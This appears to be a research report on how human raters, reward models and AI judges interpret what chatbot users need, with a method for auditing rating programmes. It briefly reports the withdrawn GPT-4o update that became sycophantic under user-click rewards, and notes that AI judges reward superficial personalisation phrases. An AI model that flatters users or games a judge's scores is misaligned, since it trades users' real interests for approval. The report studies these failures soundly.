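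The researchers also prove that a developer can drop the models that disagree most with the population without losing much accuracy. This protects users from extreme views. It could also remove the only model that reflects a rare medical need, because the test measures how often a model disagrees with most people, not whether the disagreement is justified.

### Regularizing on predicted disagreement

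Many datasets contain only one rater's choice for each pair. For these, *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking a language model to guess how a group would vote. Llama 3 70B judged each pair ten times, and the pair's margin was 1 if all ten judgements agreed, 0 if they split evenly, and 0.2 if they split 6–4. During training, a pair with a larger margin needs a wider gap in reward to fit the rater's choice equally well, so the reward model learns wider gaps for clear cases than for contested ones.

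The researchers tested this on 150 pairs of answers. Three people estimated how many of ten users would prefer each answer, and they compared the reward model's predictions with the average estimate. For requests with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For requests with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but this result comes from 25 pairs, and the correlation fell slightly on two of the other five datasets. The three people were guessing what users would want, so the test doesn't show that the predictions moved closer to real users' choices.

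The margin doesn't help the coffee drinkers with high blood pressure. If all the human votes are available and split 60–40, a margin of 0.2 increases A's lead slightly, from 0.41 to 0.45. The method can make a contested gap small compared with other gaps, but the language model's ten guesses add no facts about the user.

### Modelling raters, types and groups

Other remedies keep a record of which rater made each choice. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each rater would judge something new. The developer then decides the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for people over 60. The system repeatedly draws juries with that makeup from the raters, predicts their verdicts and combines them. The developer therefore has to state openly whose judgement counts. But Gordon and colleagues designed the method for classification,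 and a jury can include only the kinds of people who were among the raters. For interpreting requests, the developer would ideally assign seats according to how raters picture the user, which can change from one request to the next.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), by Poddar and colleagues, describes a method that infers a hidden type from a person's earlier choices, rather than naming groups in advance, and gives that type to the reward model as an extra input. Someone who has repeatedly chosen answers with health warnings would get B, and someone who has avoided them would get A. The method needs several choices from the same person, and at the time of use these must come from the actual user, because a type inferred from a paid rater describes the rater. Zhang and colleagues also note that this work, like several similar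 projects, relied on simulated disagreement. In a simulation, the researchers decide what people disagree about and how often, so the disagreement is more regular than it is among real raters.

Weighting changes how much each choice counts without changing the reward model. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides, compares three schemes. Counting every comparison equally gives steady estimates but lets the busiest raters dominate, as could happen with the 28 workers who made most of Anthropic's comparisons. Giving each rater equal weight reduces their influence but makes the estimates noisier. Setting weights by group lets the developer match the population or protect a minority.

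In the coffee example, B wins if the vote of each rater who pictured a user with high blood pressure counts more than 1.5 times as much as each other vote. A developer could also weight each vote by how much the choice matters to the user the rater pictured. The votes for A would then total 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and those for B 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The difference is again 0.34, the true difference in mean value. The votes don't show whom each rater pictured or how large the harm would be, so the developer has to record the first and get a separate estimate of the second.

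Some developers may prefer to protect whichever group does worst. Shirali and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't support this rule, because adding five points to all of one group's scores leaves its choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. The added points don't change which answer has the highest average, since they raise every answer's average equally. They treat the choice of weights as a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

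The table compares the remedies on the 60–40 coffee question.

| Remedy | What the developer must collect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Comparisons, preferably with several votes each | A on average, or B if the developer is cautious and other comparisons reveal that A's value varies more |
| Set of calibrated reward models | Several votes per comparison | Some assistants give A and others B |
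| Margin from predicted disagreement | One vote per comparison and a language model's guesses | A |
| Jury of modelled raters | Many ratings per person, with identities and characteristics | Depends on who gets the seats |
| Hidden user types | Several choices from each rater and from the user | A or B, depending on the user's earlier choices |
| Weighted groups | The group each rater belongs to or pictured, and a weight for it | B if the weight on high blood pressure exceeds 1.5 |

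None of these methods can recover a need that no rater imagined. Suppose the coffee drinker is pregnant and wants to know how much caffeine is safe. If no rater thinks of pregnancy, no vote reflects it, so giving some votes more weight doesn't help. The raters may all agree, and then a method that looks for disagreement will classify the request as clear. The developer can learn of the need only from someone who knows more, such as a rater with the right experience or the user herself.

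### Whose opinions reward models favour

Developers and outside researchers can also examine a finished reward model to see whose views it scores highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the attitudes, opinions and values reflected in reward models' scores with those of different social groups. Some models matched people overall more closely than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was consistent across models.

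If that pattern holds for other reward models, a developer who switches to a different public model to fix a bias towards one group will probably get the same bias again. The audit doesn't establish where the shared pattern comes from. The models could have learned it from similar raters, or from the text they were trained on before any rater was involved. The models showed different social stereotypes, however, so a developer would have to test each model for those separately.

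Audits of opinions are only indirect evidence about needs. A reward model could closely match older people's political views and still give a low score to the blood-pressure warning that many of them need. To test for this, an auditor could take pairs like the coffee answers and add one fact about the user to the request, such as an illness, a tight budget or a child's age. If the scores change in the right direction, the reward model can use the fact when it is present. The auditor could then remove the fact and check which answer scores higher, which would show which kind of user the scores suit by default.

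## Comparing human and AI raters with the users themselves

An auditor can discover that a reward model scores answers about coffee as if every user were healthy, but only the users who asked can confirm whether they are. The most direct way to test a rater is therefore to compare the rater's judgments with the users' own. The developer shows a user two answers to her own request and records which one she prefers. It then gives a rater the same request and answers, asks which answer the user preferred, and counts how often the rater is right.

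Users make first-party judgements, and raters make third-party judgements. A coin toss would match the user's choice half the time, so a rater who matches it 60% of the time knows only a little about users.

When a rater's choice matches the user's, it shows only that the rater predicted the user's preference. If the coffee drinker picks answer A to avoid hearing about her blood pressure, a rater who picks B is marked wrong, even though the rater may have understood her need better than she did. To find out, the developer has to ask later whether the answer met the user's need. The chatbot studies below all record only the first judgement.

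### Search assessors and searchers

Search engine researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. They pay assessors to read a query and mark which pages are relevant to it, then use the marks to compare search engines. The assessor usually didn't write the query and has to guess what the searcher wanted.

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of assessor. "Gold" assessors were task experts who had created the search topics, "silver" assessors were experts in the same task who hadn't created the topics, and "bronze" assessors were neither experts nor topic creators. Agreement between the groups was low, and changing the assessors made small but consistent differences to the search engines' scores and ranking.

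This design separates knowing the field from knowing why someone asked the question. The silver assessors had the expertise but still often disagreed with the people whose questions they were judging. A cardiologist rating the coffee answers is in the same position. Relevance to a task is also closer to need than most of what chatbot researchers have measured, because a relevant page helps with something the person is trying to do.

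People who wrote the question make mistakes too. In later research with gold and bronze assessors, the gold assessors looked again at pages that they had rejected and bronze assessors had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new assessors per topic relabelled a well-known test collection. They often disagreed with the original labels, but the ranking of search systems stayed stable, which repeats an older finding. The researchers also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, on a measure of the top ten results where 1 is perfect. They considered about 0.81 the highest reasonable score, and the leading systems were already indistinguishable from the human assessors. A system that scores much higher may have learned the original assessors' tastes.

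Whether the stable rankings mean that third-party raters are good enough depends on the kind of mistake the raters make. Suppose users prefer model Y's answer in 55 of 100 requests and model X's in the other 45. If raters guess the user's choice correctly 75% of the time, whichever model the user chose, they will prefer Y in 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 45 = 52.5 cases on average, so Y still wins but by a smaller margin.

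Suppose a second group of raters matches the user in 90 of the 100 cases, but is wrong in ten where the user chose Y because it gave them a warning they needed. These raters prefer Y in only 45 cases, so X wins. They are much more accurate than the first group but still pick the wrong model. The same problem affects training, because a reward model can average out raters' random mistakes but will learn their consistent ones.

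Two of Bailey's co-authors, Paul Thomas and Nick Craswell, later worked with colleagues at Microsoft to have a language model label search results in bulk. In a 2023 paper, they used feedback from real searchers to choose the model and its instructions, and reported that it was about as accurate as human labellers. They also found that paraphrasing the instructions could change its accuracy unpredictably, so they still needed the searchers' feedback to check it.

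### Predicting opinions, liking and feelings

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested how well people predict a stranger's opinions. Thirty American raters read short profiles of survey respondents, including their age, education, religion, political party and income, and guessed how they had answered questions with two options. The test covered 300 answers, and three raters guessed each one.

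Individual raters were right 59.6% of the time, and the majority of three was right 63.3% of the time. When the majority felt highly certain, it was right in 30 of 42 cases (71%).

These results are poor, but the task was harder than a preference rater's in one way, because the raters saw nothing that the person they were judging had said. A Project Lily rater reads the conversation itself. The study also measured people's opinions, not their needs, and someone's view on a political question has little to do with whether an answer about coffee helped her.

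Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, studied something closer to chatbot rating. They had 39 crowdworkers hold 314 conversations with a chatbot, half about an emotional experience of their own and half about a topic such as the piano. The crowdworkers scored how much they liked each conversation from one to five. Three outsiders then read 96 of the conversations and scored each one as if they had been the user.

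Users' and outsiders' liking correlated at only 0.14 for the emotional conversations and at 0.35 for the factual ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With about 50 conversations of each kind, the true correlation for the emotional conversations could easily be zero, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

The averages hid disagreements about individual conversations. Users gave the emotional conversations 3.47 on average and the outsiders gave them 3.50, so a developer who compared only averages would have thought the outsiders were excellent judges. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the conversation the lowest score for liking, while the outsiders gave it 3.67. The user and the outsiders both gave the chatbot about four out of five for empathy. The outsiders could see that the chatbot was trying to be sympathetic, but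 not that this user disliked talking to it.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from noise. The outsiders agreed so little with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25) that even their average was an unreliable measure of what outsiders thought. The study measured liking and style, which matter in a conversation held for its own sake, but a user who needs to know whether a medicine is safe may dislike the answer that helps her.

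*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reports of their own feelings with observers' judgments of them. A thousand people described a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally, in about 95 words, and reported how they had felt. Each of 500 stories then went to five observers, who tried to put themselves in the writer's place. The observers tended to overestimate the event's urgency and to rate negative emotions as slightly weaker than the writers did. They were also more likely than the writers to choose labels such as "lonely", "panicked" and "guilty".

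Feelings aren't needs either, but some of the questions came close to asking about needs. The writers also explained how much control they had over the situation and who was responsible for it, which affects whether someone needs practical advice or comfort. When the researchers gave six AI models the writer's own explanation, the models made smaller errors in predicting her ratings of the event. When the models had to use an explanation they had guessed from the story, the errors grew for five of the six.

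This is relevant to the summaries that Project Lily raters write before scoring. An accurate summary of what the user was trying to accomplish helps, but if the summary is a guess, the score may be worse than one based on the conversation alone. The experiment tested only models, so a developer would have to check whether this holds for its own human raters, for example by comparing their summaries with what users say they wanted.

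Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied chatbots that adapt their answers using information about the user. They took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had an AI model list facts about each user. Three paid raters checked the lists, and rejected or doubted many more of the facts drawn from real conversations than from invented conversations.

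Most of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations. The model turned one request for a translation into "is learning French". In another case, it attributed five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter to the user. Errors like these in a memory summary could mislead even a careful rater.

The researchers then had models write one answer using facts that the raters considered relevant, and one without them. In 54.6% of comparisons, the raters thought the personalised answer was no better than the generic one. But these raters were strangers to the WildChat users, who could have judged the personalised answers more or less favourably. The researchers acknowledge that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

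### How AI judges replace raters

An AI judge is a language model that a developer uses in place of a human rater. It works quickly and costs little, so a developer can use it for far more comparisons. Somebody still has to specify what makes one answer better than another, and developers have done this in several ways.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and later to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices help to train a reward model, as a human rater's would. In the original version, AI feedback covered harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. Human raters therefore still interpreted what users wanted, and the principles mostly reflected Anthropic's view of what users shouldn't receive.

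In other projects, the AI supplies the preferences too. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to train AI judges to predict how a population would split between two answers. Because few datasets contain enough human votes on each pair, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cast about 110,000 votes while playing randomly chosen personas. They treated ten votes on a pair as the population's preference.

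Their best judge agreed with the majority of these simulated votes 87% of the time. On a separate dataset with human judgements, the best agreement they report is 73%. The two datasets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how far the personas differ from people. But only the second figure measures agreement with people. If Gemini's personas rarely consider high blood pressure, a judge can predict their votes perfectly and still overlook patients who have it.

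Expert-written rubrics give the AI judge less freedom. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for each health conversation and assigned points to each criterion. A model then checks which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for the coffee question might award five points for mentioning blood pressure and two for keeping the answer short. Answer B would get five and answer A two, because the doctor decided the warning matters more than brevity.

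A rubric makes that decision visible, so other people can object to it. It also reflects the doctor's interpretation of what the patient needs. Many of HealthBench's conversations are synthetic, so there is no real patient who can say whether the doctor understood her. A good rubric can partly make up for this by rewarding answers that ask for missing information, which is one of the things HealthBench tests.

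AI judges also apply unwritten preferences. In Zhang, Liu and August's study, models marked 40–60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a request, while each human rater marked about 20%. The models agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) more than the people did (0.43), and much more than the models agreed with the people (0.30). Polling five AI judges would therefore make a developer more confident in a view that people don't share.

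Some of the AI judges gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". People were almost indifferent to these phrases. The models that added them most often when writing also rewarded them most when judging, although this pattern comes from only five models. An assistant trained on such a judge's scores could learn to look attentive without being more useful.

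It is hard to tell how much of the feedback behind current products comes from people and how much from AI. The Project Lily leak shows that OpenAI was still paying hundreds of people to rate conversations in 2026, but not what share of its feedback they provided. Even a published figure would be unreliable if raters secretly used chatbots. A useful disclosure would give separate proportions for helpfulness, safety and style, since a developer could use people for one and models for another.

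### AI and human accuracy on the same people

A comparison is fairest when human and AI judges get the same information about the same people, as in the two comparisons in the table. The survey scores are percentages of correct guesses. The emotion scores are F1 (out of 100), measured against the feelings the writers reported.

| Study | What the judges predicted | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
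| Dong and colleagues | Survey answers | 59.6 alone, 63.3 by majority of three | 62.3 (GPT-4) |
| Dong and colleagues | Survey answers, when highly certain | 71.4 by majority of three | 79.2 (GPT-4) |
| Sun and colleagues | Positive emotions | 61.5 | 55.6 (GPT-5.2), 49.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Sun and colleagues | Negative emotions | 56.4 | 63.0 (GPT-5.2), 63.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

GPT-4 did about as well as a panel of three people on the survey. Dong and colleagues conclude that it beat people on cases where it was highly certain, but they base this on 38 correct guesses out of 48 for GPT-4 and 30 out of 42 for the panel. The difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 and the panel were certain about different sets of cases.

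The emotion results also depend on the scoring. The table averages a separate score for each story. Pooling all the labels for positive emotions instead gives Claude a score of 53.5 and the observers 52.5. So the evidence supports using AI judges as a rough substitute for strangers, but it doesn't show that either is a good substitute for the person herself.

Dong and colleagues also tested AI judges on PRISM, whose participants had scored answers to their own messages. This is closer to the test described at the start of this section. After the researchers removed pairs with nearly equal scores, an AI judge picked the participant's preferred answer 72.8% of the time with a profile of the participant and 68.5% of the time without one. Most of its success therefore came from recognising answers that people in general prefer. Details such as the participant's age and religion added only about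 four percentage points.

No human raters took the PRISM test, so it can't show whether people would have done better. GPT-4, the best judge, was much more reliable when it reported high certainty, with 108 correct choices out of 120, but it was that certain in only about 12% of cases. A developer could accept an AI judge's high-certainty choices and spend money on asking users about the rest. The developer should still check some of the high-certainty choices, because a judge can be confident that a user is healthy only because nobody mentioned an illness.

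Newer models may predict people better than GPT-4 did, but neither models nor people can infer a user's blood pressure from a profile that leaves it out.

### Asking users directly

If strangers and AI models are both bad at guessing what users need, the obvious alternative is to let users rate the answers they receive. A user knows why she asked, and she can rate her own conversation without revealing it to anyone else.

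Many people already judge models this way for themselves. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all AI specialists or other technical users. Most had tested models informally on their own tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its test scores suggested. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% chose clarity, and 41% chose fit with the way they work, which only the user can judge with any confidence.

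The researchers also rewrote coding problems to suit imagined users and had AI judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the win rate for a beginner rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the rewritten ones. It was 6% when the problems were reworded without being adapted to the beginner. A model's success on standard requests may therefore not be a good predictor of its success on a particular person's requests. However, no real beginner confirmed the judges' choices.

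Training a model on users' approval can go wrong, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering. That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

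OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and its other tests, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers, as third-party judges, had noticed something that the users' first-party ratings missed.

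Users may still be able to judge their own needs. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how someone feels within seconds of reading an answer, and most people never click either. Someone who asks whether her business plan is good may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and regret it six months later. If OpenAI had asked her then, her judgement would still have been first-party, but much more useful. The update also included several other changes, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from using clicks.

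Votes from other people are even weaker evidence. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. Four AI judges then tried to predict the ranking. Claude's predictions had an average correlation of 0.18 with the votes, and the other three judges' correlations were slightly below zero.

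When the researchers asked models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the sites themselves, popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable wording. The researchers describe this as a gap between AI preference and real user engagement.

Before closing that gap, a developer should ask whether votes are the right target. Most voters didn't ask the question, so they are third parties as well. They may upvote an amusing story about coffee that doesn't help the person with high blood pressure. Votes also didn't match people's choices in a side-by-side test, in which 100 people compared ordinary AI answers with real answers from the sites and preferred the AI's 60% of the time.

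### How to audit a rating programme

A developer can recruit a few hundred volunteers to measure how well its raters understand users. Each volunteer should bring a real request and, before seeing any answers, write down what she needs the answer for. If she writes it afterwards, a persuasive answer may change what she says she wanted. She then chooses between two answers shown in random order and explains her choice. Human raters and AI judges get the same information they would have in their normal work. They predict what she needed the answer for and which answer she chose, then record which one they would choose under their ordinary guidelines.

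The last two questions can have different answers. A rater may predict that the coffee drinker chose A and still pick B because a guideline requires health warnings. If raters predict users' choices well but have to follow a guideline that favors other responses, replacing the raters won't bring the ratings closer to what users chose.

Suppose the raters match 190 of 300 users, the same result as Dong and colleagues' panel. The match rate p is 63.3%, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

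1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.633 × 0.367/300) ≈ 0.055

The true rate is therefore probably between about 58% and 69%. The raters do better than chance, but the developer can't tell whether they are slightly or moderately better. With 1,200 users, the margin of error would shrink to about 2.7 points. These formulas assume the cases are independent, so it is better to ask 300 people about one request each than 30 people about ten each. The developer should also spread the work over many raters, so that one careless rater can't affect a large part of the result.

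Comparing human raters with an AI judge needs care because both judge the same users. Suppose the AI's judgments match what 187 users wanted, the raters' match what 190 wanted, and exactly one of the two is right in 91 cases. The difference is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points. The developer has no reason to think either is better, and could choose by cost or by the kinds of mistake each makes.

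Even good raters will miss some of the users' choices, because users change their minds. In the study of people's own ChatGPT histories, participants repeated their choices only 68% of the time. If this is because they chose against a stable preference one time in five, a rater who knew every user's stable preference would still match only 80% of the recorded choices. The developer can estimate this limit by asking some volunteers to choose again a few days later. It should also calculate how often always picking the longer answer would match the users' choices, because raters who can't beat that rule add little.

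Once the volunteers have had time to use the answer, the developer should then ask them again, this time about what they did, whether the answer met the need they wrote down at the start, and whether anything important was missing. A day may be enough to find out whether code worked, but it could take weeks for advice about a job or an illness. Someone with medical training should check health answers separately, since a patient who took a wrong dose without ill effects may report that all went well.

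Some volunteers won't reply. If 60% do, and 70% of them say the answer met their need, the true figure for all volunteers could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on how many of the others had their need met. Paying people to reply narrows this range more reliably than assuming that those who didn't reply were satisfied.

Follow-up also can't show how the rejected answer would have worked out. To learn that, the developer needs a second group of users who each receive only one of the two answers, chosen at random. If one kind of answer meets the need 60% of the time and the other 70%, about 350 users per answer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer can then check whether raters prefer the kind of answer that meets users' needs more often.

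Putting the choices and the follow-up together helps to explain the raters' mistakes.

| Did the rater predict the user's choice? | Did the chosen answer meet the need? | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whether the rater also wrote down the right purpose, or was lucky |
| Yes | No | Whether both were won over by flattery, confidence or length |
| No | Yes | What the rater assumed about the user |
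| No | No | Whether the rater's own choice would have worked better |

Finally, the developer should report the results by group, grouping users by circumstances that could change the right answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people who ask health questions have high blood pressure. If raters match 40% of these users and 70% of the others, the overall rate is an acceptable-looking 67%, even though the rate for users with high blood pressure is below the 50% expected by chance. That low rate suggests that the raters are treating these users as healthy.

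With 100 people in the group, the margin of error is almost ten points, so the developer should recruit more of them and then weight the group by its share of all users in the overall figure. It should also choose which groups to check before looking at the results, because if it checks 20 independent groups in which nothing is wrong, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual at the 5% level. A second sample from the group that looks worst would show whether the problem is real before anyone rewrites the guidelines or dismisses a rater.
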